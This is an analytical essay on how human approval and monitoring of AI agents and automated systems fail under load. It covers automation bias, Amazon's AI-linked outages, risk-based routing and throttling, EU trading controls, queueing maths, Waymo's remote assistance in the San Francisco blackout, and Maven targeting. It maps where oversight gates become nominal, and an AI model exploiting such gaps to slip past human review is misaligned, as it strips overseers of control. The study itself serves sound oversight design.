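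One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogging pipe that set off the accident.

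In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly manually. One pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where crews spend more time monitoring than steering, so the case also illustrates Bainbridge's point about practice. American news reports focused more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace.

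Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is. The operators did make mistakes. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. In one of her counterexamples, the blame fell on the machine, the Therac-25, which gave radiotherapy patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. The technicians' only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain, and investigators had months to trace the cause before the press took up the story.

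A reviewer who signs a change is in a weaker position than those technicians, because the log will show that the relevant facts were on the screen. If the log also records how long the screen was open and how many changes were waiting, an investigator can see whether the reviewer had any real chance to read those facts.

### Amazon on both sides

Both sides of the debate can cite a December 2025 fault at Amazon. It disrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers of AWS, its cloud division, what they are spending. The *Financial Times* linked the disruption to Amazon's AI coding tools. Amazon blamed a user error in setting access controls, according to GeekWire. It nonetheless listed "mandatory peer review for production access" among its new safeguards, which means that a colleague has to check before an engineer gets access to live systems.

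In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed for nearly six hours. The *Financial Times* reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the site's infrastructure, had said in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried the same reporting and quoted the note on new uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

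Amazon disputes this account. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the company told *Fortune* it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. She also cites CNBC's reporting that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. It is therefore unclear whether the sign-off became a formal rule, though the documents reporters saw do point to more human review.

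Amazon also stated that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a "user error" spread further than it should have. Amazon said an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki. This supports the sceptics' case, because a person stood between the agent and the live site and accepted its suggestion, and Amazon then gave that person's error as the cause. In Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, the commentator Corey Quinn added that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026.

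In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a senior figure in Amazon's security division, told *The Register* that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", in remarks reported by The Next Web. He compared them with hospital nurses, who run to every alarm on their first day but respond less and less after weeks of false ones. He gave no error rates. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* (2026) reports that problems inside Amazon led the company to prefer automated limits on what agents may do. *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said in November that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake".

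Brandwine would hold whoever deploys an agent accountable for what it does, without asking them to approve each step. This is fair if that person also decides what the agent can access. Otherwise it extends the crumple zone to actions that nobody saw. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer checkpoints, because customers can run far more agents on its cloud if no one has to approve each action.

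The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a senior engineer can study a handful of code changes in a day, while Brandwine was describing rapid, repeated approvals. But if AI tools multiply the number of code changes, senior engineers could end up approving them in the same way.

### Faults of design and staffing

Defenders of approval can accept much of this and reply that it describes badly run cells. Someone chose how many changes each reviewer would get, whether reviewers would still do the underlying work, and who would gain from approval. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, and they suggest many remedies. Software can check whatever needs no judgement and group an agent's related actions, so that a reviewer reads one complete change instead of forty prompts. For important decisions, reviewers can record their own view before they see the agent's. They can rotate between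 tasks and regularly do the work without AI. Organisations can drop output targets and prevent anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. Bainbridge made similar suggestions, including a spell of manual control in every shift. If people had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted it to decide by methods and at a pace they could follow, even if that was less efficient.

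Planting known errors in the queue directly addresses the habit of approving. In the earlier example, the reviewer saw a harmful change every two and a half days. If the cell plants one error in every 50 changes, the same reviewer also sees four planted errors a day and quickly learns whether they caught them. Bainbridge warned against a related idea, making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted may reduce that problem.

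The other remedies have limits. Research that Green cites finds that training reduces automation bias without removing it. Mitchell and colleagues took their list from several fields, added some ideas of their own, and have not tested the whole package on people who oversee agents. They acknowledge that users may dislike the extra friction and that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Practice, breaks and second reviewers also take staff time, so an organisation that adopted AI to save staff time has a reason to skip them. The sceptics' case is therefore more convincing as a prediction of what organisations will do under pressure than as a claim about what people can do.

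That prediction would be weaker if reviewers at full production volume caught as many seeded errors after six months as they did in their first week. This is a better test than the approval rate, since 99% approval could mean an excellent system or an inattentive reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that attentive reviewers should also spend longer on complicated changes, ask for more information when the stakes rise, and reject more when the system gets worse. A fall in rejections should reflect a real improvement in the system. If reviewers who regularly work without AI keep their scores on unaided tests, the argument about fading practice doesn't hold for that cell. Elish's argument would be weaker if inquiries into failures regularly held the people who set the staffing and permissions responsible, not just the person who signed the approval.

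The most direct test would be to run the same system on comparable work with and without the approval gate, and count the harmful changes that take effect in each case. If the counts were the same, the sceptics would be right that approval at that gate is nominal, however attentive its reviewers seemed.

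## The case for fewer human decisions and a slower system

A cell that can no longer read everything can send fewer changes to people or slow down the system that produces them. Supporters of each remedy accept the sceptics' account of what happens when a few people review the output of a fast system, but they conclude that the organisation should keep the cell and redesign how work reaches it.

Reviewers under pressure already choose what to read. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of work in which AI drafts and people check, treats each minute spent on one draft as a delay for every task behind it. As the queue grows, reviewers in the model become more selective about which drafts they check. The model describes sensible behaviour and does not report what real reviewers did. It does suggest that if an organisation has no rule for rationing attention, reviewers will ration it anyway,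 with no record of what each of them skipped.

### Routing changes by risk

Under risk-tiered routing, people write the rules for ordinary changes and decide only the exceptions. ITIL's "standard" changes, which staff can make without seeking approval each time, are an older version of the idea. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues for it in software, because having a person read every line limits the agents' output to what people can review. A high-risk code change may need independent analysis, extra tests, a security check, the owner's review and a trial release to a few users, while a correction to the documentation needs far less. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that security specialists are also impatient with human-in-the-loop review as companies prepare to run thousands of agents.

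A program called a router sorts the changes, usually by some version of four questions:

- **Reversibility:** how quickly and completely could someone undo the change?
- **Reach:** how many people and systems, and how much money, does it affect?
- **Novelty:** how far does it differ from changes the cell has already handled?
- **Confidence:** how sure is the system, and how good is its evidence?

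*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* has a similar list, which also includes whether automatic checks conflict and whether a qualified person is available. It warns against merging these factors into one unexplained score. A sum can hide the factor that matters most. Deleting one former customer's records may look safe on reach, novelty and confidence even though nobody can restore them.

Take an online shop whose AI agents change prices, stock levels and customer accounts:

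1. An agent proposes a change, and the router reads the basic facts from fixed fields, such as the products affected, the money involved and whether the old settings are on file.
2. Fixed rules block anything that breaks an exact limit, such as a refund larger than the original payment.
3. The router scores the remaining changes on the four questions.
4. Changes that nobody can undo go to people whatever their other scores, and so do changes of class or role. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls this kind of minimum an approval floor and keeps it in place however well routine work has gone.
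5. Fixed rules pass changes that look safe on all four questions, such as a 3% price cut on one pair of socks.
6. Everything else goes to a reviewer, along with the scores. A new discount on all children's shoes is easy to reverse, but it could affect thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake.

Confidence is the weakest of the four scores because it often comes from the system under review. A careful cell would send low-confidence changes to people but never use high confidence as a reason to skip human review.

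*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, the router Meta uses for code, which combines fixed checks, a risk score for each code change and a review by a language model. If an automated procedure, called a runbook, produced the change, the runbook must also have a good record over the previous 60 days: no incidents, few changes reversed or rejected by people, and enough changes to judge it by. RADAR excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that automation cannot alter the testing system without human oversight. Changes written by people must meet separate conditions on their author, scope and content.

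An agent's clean record is evidence only about the type of change it covers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that hundreds of successful service restarts don't establish that the same agent can safely replace passwords, and proposes widening an agent's freedom one type of action at a time. It cites a proposed threshold of about 95% of changes approved without edits, but notes that no measurement supports the figure. Sample size also matters, because nine approvals out of ten give much less certainty than ninety out of a hundred, though the percentage is the same. Before letting a type of change through without human review, a cell should also check how many approved changes of that type people later had to undo.

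### A thousand changes a day

Suppose the shop's agents propose 1,000 changes a day and fixed rules block 20 of them. Ten of the other 980 are harmful in ways no rule describes. The cell has five reviewers who can each review for six hours a day, or 1,800 minutes in total. Assume they catch 40% of the harmful changes they review if they spend just under two minutes on each change, 55% with four minutes and 80% with twelve.

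| Routing | Changes people read | Harmful changes among them | Minutes per change | Harmful changes caught | Harmful changes let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 980 | 10 | 1.8 | 4 | 6 |
| Router finds nine in ten harmful changes | 150 | 9 | 12 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Router finds half | 150 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Cautious router finds all | 450 | 10 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The detection rates are invented, but there is evidence that less time makes reviews worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid.

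With routing, the share of harmful changes caught is the share the router finds multiplied by the share of those that reviewers then catch. Routing is an improvement only if this exceeds the share reviewers would catch by reading everything quickly. In the shop, reviewers catch 80% of the harmful changes routed to them and would catch 40% by reading everything quickly, so the router has to find more than half. If they could catch 60% in a two-minute look, the router would need to find more than three-quarters. Routing therefore helps a cell less when its errors are easy to spot, and a poor router does more harm there.

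False alarms also do damage. The cautious router in the table misses nothing, but it sends people three times as many changes as the router that misses one in ten. Reviewers then have a third as much time for each change, so more harm gets through. Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a cell at high volume. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calculates that a 1% rate produces 10,000 needless reviews for every million harmless actions.

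### Holding the system to the reviewers' pace

Routing alone doesn't stop the shop's agents from doubling their output next year. Reid and colleagues, who work at Australia's Gradient Institute, proposed a direct limit in August 2026. The organisation sets the largest review load that one reviewer can sustain in a given period, separately for each risk tier. It then tracks six measures:

- the age of the approval queue, meaning how long changes have been waiting;
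- approvals per hour;
- dwell time, or how long a reviewer spends on each change;
- the escalation rate;
- the override rate, or how often reviewers overrule the system;
- the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch.

The measures need to be interpreted together. If approvals per hour have risen while dwell time and overrides have fallen, a short queue may mean that reviewers are reading less. A target for queue age alone would encourage this.

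If the load exceeds the limit, the system must introduce delays, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers rather than let the surplus through unread. The shop's limit is 150 changes a day, at twelve minutes each. If the router sends 210 changes to people on the first day of a sale, the system could hold 60 until the next day or pause enough low-priority agents to remove 60 from the queue. Otherwise the shop would need two more reviewers, since the extra 60 changes would take 720 minutes to review.

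Reid and colleagues propose the rule but report no trial of it. They also leave each organisation to decide how much work a reviewer can sustain, so a manager could set the limit so high that it never applies. The software would have to enforce the limit, because someone with a sales target can ignore a warning on a dashboard. Delay can also do harm, as when a security hole needs fixing, so the cell has to reserve some capacity for urgent changes.

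Hiring is the least durable of the three responses if the volume keeps growing. Naito defines a reviewing organisation's load as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows at a yearly rate *g*, a one-off increase in capacity by a factor of *k* postpones overload by ln(*k*) / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30% growth, doubling the staff postpones overload by 2.6 years, compared with 11.4 years for permanently removing 95% of the load.

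Routing is also a one-off reduction, so the same formula applies. In the shop it cuts the number of changes people read from 980 to 150. That would offset about seven years of growth at 30% a year, but less than three if the agents' output doubled every year. A cap on volume stops the number of changes from growing, so the load can rise only if each change takes longer to review.

Naito's argument is about institutions that anyone can send work to. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Unlike a patent office facing outside applicants, a company can switch off the agents that create its work. Naito therefore excludes organisations that control their own volume, giving the example of AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff. If a company's own agents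 overload its cell, someone has chosen to let them run faster than the cell can review.

### Trading rules in the European Union

In algorithmic trading, a program decides at least part of an order, such as its price or timing, and trading is too fast for a person to approve every order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore requires investment firms to combine fixed limits, human monitoring and an emergency stop.

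People make some decisions before trading starts. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm that executes orders, and any substantial update to it. The firm also sets limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the number of markets it may use. People must also review later changes to the live trading environment, and review bigger changes in more depth.

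Automatic controls then check each order before it reaches the market. They block orders that are unusually large or priced outside a set range, and they limit how many messages the firm can send. Another control shuts the system down after a trading strategy has repeated a preset number of times, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. As in the Gradient Institute's proposal, the machine has to wait for a person, but here the trigger is repetition rather than staff workload.

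A firm can submit an order that the controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk managers must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. People thus handle the exceptions, as the supporters of routing recommend.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control team that doesn't report to that trader both watch it trade in real time. The software must alert them within five seconds of a relevant event, and the firm must then act "as soon as possible". A fast algorithm can send many orders in five seconds, so the limits have to contain most of the damage before anyone reads the alert.

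If the limits aren't enough, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every market it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". To cancel selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through.

Firms must also test their systems and controls every year against twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. A cell that oversees AI agents could run a similar test by replaying twice the volume of its busiest day and measuring what the reviewers miss. The regulation requires a "sufficient number" of skilled staff but doesn't specify a ratio of people to orders.

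These requirements still apply. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published guidance on 26 February 2026 for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA expects firms to have all the pre-trade controls in Article 15 of the regulation. Automatic blocks are mandatory, and ESMA strongly recommends additional warnings that leave the decision to the trader. It also wants firms to set the limits from data, revise them periodically and record how often they are triggered.

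The EU's system uses this mixture, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. CMS reports that a 2022 review found firms' use and governance of pre-trade controls often inconsistent and not always robust. Neither ESMA's announcement nor the summary gives the number of harmful orders the controls have stopped. Trading also suits fixed limits unusually well because a program can compare each order's price and size with a threshold, while a change to an area's purpose or a person's role has no such number to compare.

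### Objections and replies

The cell's statistics can't include changes that the router never sends to it. In the shop, reviewers catch 80% of the harmful changes they see, whether the router finds 90% of all harmful changes or only 50%. Their record looks equally good in both cases, but more than twice as much harm gets through with the poorer router.

Supporters of routing reply that people should also check a sample of the changes the router passes. Suppose the shop's reviewers examine 20 of the 830 passed changes each day and recognise every harmful one. They would find a harmful change about once every 41 working days with the better router, and about once every eight with the poorer one. Random sampling can expose a bad router, but it takes weeks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sampling more heavily where the router is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match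 the real mix of changes. The cell would have to repeat the sampling whenever the agents, the rules or the type of work changed.

Naito proposes counting features of submissions, such as a patent application's claims, pages and citations, and capping the total load, which avoids judging their content. If AI chose which submissions deserve review, its errors would affect what people see, and if people chose, they would use up the time that the filter was supposed to save. A company could similarly count the accounts, files or money a change affects. Counts are harder to get wrong than judgements of risk, but they don't identify small changes with serious consequences, so they are better for limiting the volume of changes than for deciding which ones are safe.

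Another objection is that people who see only exceptions forget what normal looks like. Bainbridge described a similar loss of practice in plant operators. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* presents its application to software agents only as an analogy, not a measured result. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people, to maintain their skills and provide training data for the AI. The shop could combine this with its sampling by having reviewers decide the 20 changes themselves before seeing what the system did. At twelve minutes each, that would take four of the cell's 30 hours a day. Reid and colleagues don't say how much practice is enough, and a manager looking for savings would probably cut those four hours first.

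The objection to throttling is mainly commercial, because a firm that slows its agents may lose to one that doesn't. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of code changes a day. The company used to ban all changes during important sales periods such as the holiday season. The bans reduced the risk of failures but made developers less productive, and the company has replaced them with a system that adjusts to the risk of each change. This is evidence against stopping all changes, but a firm could still throttle only those that need human review. In the shop, 830 of the 1,000 daily changes would never wait for a reviewer.

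Slowing agents down may also lose less useful work than their output suggests. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a study of coding sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the saved version of the project. People would have thrown away some of the work that a throttle prevents, although a throttle can't pick out that work in advance.

Regulation can reduce the competitive penalty by applying the same limits to every firm. The EU does this for algorithmic trading, but orders within the limits still go through at machine speed. A law that limited a whole industry to the speed of its human reviewers would require firms to give up far more.

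## Can a cell clear decisions as fast as they arrive?

How much a human approval gate slows a system down depends on how many changes arrive, how long people take over each one and how many people there are to decide. Together these give the cell's utilisation, the share of the reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up:

utilisation = arrivals per hour × hours per decision ÷ number of reviewers

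Below 100%, the cell keeps up on average. Above 100%, a backlog grows for as long as the rush lasts.

### Why queues form before a cell is full

Ten reviewers who take four minutes over each change can decide 150 an hour. Nothing would wait if one change arrived every 24 seconds and each took exactly four minutes, but changes arrive in clusters and some take longer than others, so queues form even when the cell has spare capacity. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average wait in hours equals the chance that every reviewer is busy when a change arrives, divided by the number of additional changes the cell could decide per hour.

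| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Chance that all ten are busy | Spare capacity per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80% | 41% | 30 | 49 seconds |
| 142.5 | 95% | 83% | 7.5 | 6.6 minutes |
| 180 | 120% | Soon 100% | None | Backlog grows by 30 every hour |

Raising arrivals by 19%, from 120 an hour to 142.5, makes the average wait eight times as long, although the cell can still keep up. At 120 an hour, ten reviewers are idle for a fifth of the time. If a manager cut the cell to eight for that reason, the remaining reviewers would need every minute of the hour to decide 120 changes, so they could never catch up after a cluster of arrivals, and the queue would tend to keep growing.

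A backlog also outlasts the rush that caused it. After two hours of 180 arrivals an hour, 60 changes are waiting, and a new one waits about 24 minutes. The reviewers then need two more hours to clear the backlog if arrivals fall to 120 an hour, or eight hours if arrivals fall only to 142.5.

The calculation assumes that any reviewer can take any change. In a cell with specialised seats, one person can have a long queue even if the cell looks well staffed overall. Suppose only one person may decide changes that affect the airspace, and 12 arrive each hour, each taking four minutes to decide. That person is busy 80% of the time, the same as the ten reviewers handling 120 changes an hour, but the average wait is 16 minutes instead of 49 seconds because nobody else can help when two changes arrive together.

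Keeping ten seats filled day and night also takes many more than ten people. In reply to US Senator Edward J. Markey's questions about remote staff, Tesla said that a typical operator shift has 7.5 hours of active work and that operators work at most five days in a row (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). At five such shifts a week, ten seats need 45 people, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

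Reviewers can end a backlog more quickly by spending less time on each change. If the ten reviewers cut their time from four minutes to three, they can decide 200 changes an hour, which is enough to keep up with the 180 that arrive, but the formula doesn't measure whether their decisions are right.

### One person, many machines

Many machines need a person only now and then. A delivery robot runs by itself until something blocks the pavement, and an AI agent may work on a program for an hour before it asks for a decision. Researchers who study how people control robots use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can look after:

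machines per person = time a machine runs unaided ÷ time per intervention + 1

Suppose robots run for 20 minutes between requests and need 30 seconds of help each time. The fan-out is then 41, because one person can help one robot while the other 40 run. If snow makes the robots ask for help every two minutes, the fan-out falls to 5, and a person in charge of 41 robots has about eight times as many as they can handle.

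Even in good weather, 41 is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots need help one at a time and that the person never pauses. Keeping the person busy 80% of the time would mean about 33 robots. The 30 seconds must also include the time it takes to understand each robot's situation. If that adds a minute, the fan-out drops from 41 to 14.

More capable AI agents let one person supervise more of them only if review time grows more slowly than the work under review. An agent that writes code for two hours and then needs 20 minutes of review gives a fan-out of 7. If a better agent works for eight hours and produces four times as much to read, the review takes 80 minutes and the fan-out is still 7.

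Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published more than most companies about its remote staff. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle it might drive around, it sends a question to a human remote-assistance agent. The agent answers, the car's software accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to a pool that serves all the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent.

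Not every car is on the road at once, so the working ratio of cars to agents is lower. The fleet drives over four million miles a week. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. Seventy agents provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week and the cars give over 400,000 rides, so agents can spend an average of at most 1.8 minutes per ride, including idle time and routine jobs such as checking whether a car is clean.

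These numbers don't measure how busy the agents are. In its letter to the senator, Waymo withheld the frequency of requests and its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential business information, but said that requests per mile have fallen and that the car resolves a "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. The staffing figure may also be out of date, since Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

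The senator's office pays close attention to transmission delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. The agents answer questions, and an extra tenth of a second is a small part of a reply that takes several seconds. It hardly matters when a car has already waited in a queue for minutes. Transmission delay would matter a great deal if the agents steered the cars.

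### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent before going.

Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

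Over those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest by hand. Waymo points out that the total includes cars held up by traffic and by other drivers' erratic behaviour, as well as stops at dark signals. The filing doesn't separate these causes, so the number of stops due to slow answers is unknown.

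*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, cites 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and the city estimates that they spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, and that its staff recorded only some of the incidents because they were busy with the emergency.

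The hotline was a second queue, with calls from people in charge of ambulances and fire engines. Waymo assigns coordination with emergency services to a senior team based entirely in the United States. If that team was handling both stranded cars and hotline calls that evening, it could have been much more overloaded than the total of 70 agents suggests.

Average load can't explain what happened. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had produced one request that took an agent 30 seconds, the total would have been 58 hours of work, which five or six people could do between noon and 11 pm. But if half of those requests had come in a single hour and taken two minutes each because the streets were in chaos, Waymo would have needed 117 people for that hour. The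 true figures aren't public. Waymo does describe a "concentrated spike" in requests, and only agents certified for a given type of request can handle it, so fewer than 70 people may have been able to help.

The power cut also broke the waiting-time calculation's assumption that one request doesn't make another more likely. Hundreds of cars met the same problem at once. Waiting cars then added to the congestion, which probably led other cars to stop and request help, so the backlog could generate more requests. On an ordinary day the queue partly clears without agents, because most cars resolve their own requests before an agent responds. During the power cut, a car that would not cross a dark intersection without confirmation waited in the road, and its request stayed in the queue.

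The fan-out figures from the robot example suggest how hard it would be to staff such an evening. If 829 cars each ran for 20 minutes between requests and needed 30 seconds of help, 21 agents could serve them. If the cars ran for only two minutes between requests, they would need 166 agents, more than twice as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. A company that kept 166 people ready would leave most of them idle on almost all other days.

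Waymo's main remedies detect the surge or reduce it. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, which could shorten the 55 minutes between the start of the surge and the suspension. Waymo can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. Marking a region is a class change. One decision can replace thousands of nearly identical questions, but a wrong mark would affect every car in the region.

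Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was only then adjusting them to the size of its fleet. The requests worked for a few hundred cars but became a bottleneck for a larger fleet, even though each car behaved as designed.

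Extra staff would still help with problems that nobody has thought to mark on a map. The Voice of San Francisco reports that at a later hearing, Bilal Mahmood of the city's Board of Supervisors contrasted a legal requirement of 30 seconds with waits of 50 minutes and called for a workforce that can expand in emergencies. A cell can keep such a reserve by training people from other departments and practising how to call them in. It should also test itself against a larger surge than last year's busiest day. The EU's trading rules require tests at twice the recent peak, but requests rise almost tenfold when robots go from sending one every 20 minutes to one every two.

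### Seventy-two seconds for a target

The US Army's hopes for Maven, its AI-assisted targeting system, imply far less time per decision than most of the cells described so far have. Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour. The 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell has 20 people, or 72,000 person-seconds an hour. If it had to make all 1,000 decisions alone, it would have at most 72 person-seconds for each.

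Everyone who handles a target shares the 72 seconds. If three people each look at it, they have an average of 24 seconds each. A single officer who had to approve all 1,000 targets would have 3.6 seconds for each. These limits assume that all 20 people do nothing else and never wait for each other. At 80% utilisation, which leaves some room for targets that arrive in clusters, the 72 seconds becomes 58.

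The goal counts targets that people dismiss as well as those they choose, so it is less extreme than it first appears. If a cell rejects 900 candidates in 20 person-seconds each, it has nine person-minutes for each of the remaining 100. Whether 20 seconds is enough depends on the object. An analyst may recognise a civilian bus immediately but need much longer to tell a decoy launcher from a real one. The goal also refers to firing units in general, and Probasco doesn't say how many people would share the work. The 72 seconds is therefore an estimate of what the goal would mean for one cell of the size that made Maven famous, not a measurement of how anyone works.

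Reported strike rates are much lower. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) cites CSIS for a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, or 13 to 21 an hour, after the first three weeks of the 2026 American campaign in Iran. If 20 people had been on duty day and night, they would have had 58 to 96 person-minutes per target. On the first day, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, 20 people would have had at most 29 person-minutes per target.

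Neither Pigman nor CSIS reports how many people selected, checked or approved the targets, which leaves a large gap in these comparisons. CSIS infers from the software supplier's growth claims that Maven now has roughly 80,000 users, so many cells may have shared the work. The public figures also leave out how many targets staff had prepared before the war and how many they rejected during it. If they rejected nine candidates for every one struck, 20 people would have had between six and ten person-minutes per decision, not an hour or more. American forces could sustain hundreds of attacks a day, but the strike rate doesn't show whether anyone had enough time to judge them.

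Reviewers could come under still more time pressure. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The official didn't define "fast". If it meant that the same staff would receive 50 times as many proposals, a cell that once spent ten minutes on each would have 12 seconds. Reviewers could keep most of their ten minutes if only the gathering of evidence became faster.

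### More proposals than reviewers

In one of the US Air Force's 2025 trials of AI planning aids, software produced about ten possible plans in seconds, while a human team took about a quarter of an hour to draw up three. A general who described the results said that not all of the software's plans were workable. If an officer needs five minutes to check each plan properly, checking ten takes 50 minutes, longer than the human team took to write its three. The software saves time overall only if people can discard bad plans quickly or safely leave some unread.

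The best evidence of what reviewers do when proposals multiply comes from a mid-sized software company, which He, Agarwal and colleagues studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

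The company reached its goal after ten months. In April 2026 the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using the tools and, under their preferred assumptions, attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. They can't establish how much of the remaining increase it caused. Whatever the cause, the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times.

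| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The company kept up mainly by sending a smaller share of changes to human reviewers. Reviewers still handled more changes in total, but they approved most of the extra ones without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The number of detailed reviews grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, and the rest of the added changes did not get a detailed review. The utilisation formula predicts this if a careful review takes a fixed amount of time and reviewers have little spare time.

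A reviewer may read a sound change closely and have nothing to say, so a silent approval isn't necessarily careless. But the typical reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to consider, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Giving every line the same attention as before would have taken considerably more time.

A company can clear its queue without making careful review any faster. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of pull requests went from the first piece of work to the final decision. For all pull requests, it rose to nearly 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those that received a human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed detailed human review.

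Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the fear that less human review quickly leads to a wave of failures. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss service failures, undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The share of reversals can also stay low because the total number of changes is growing.

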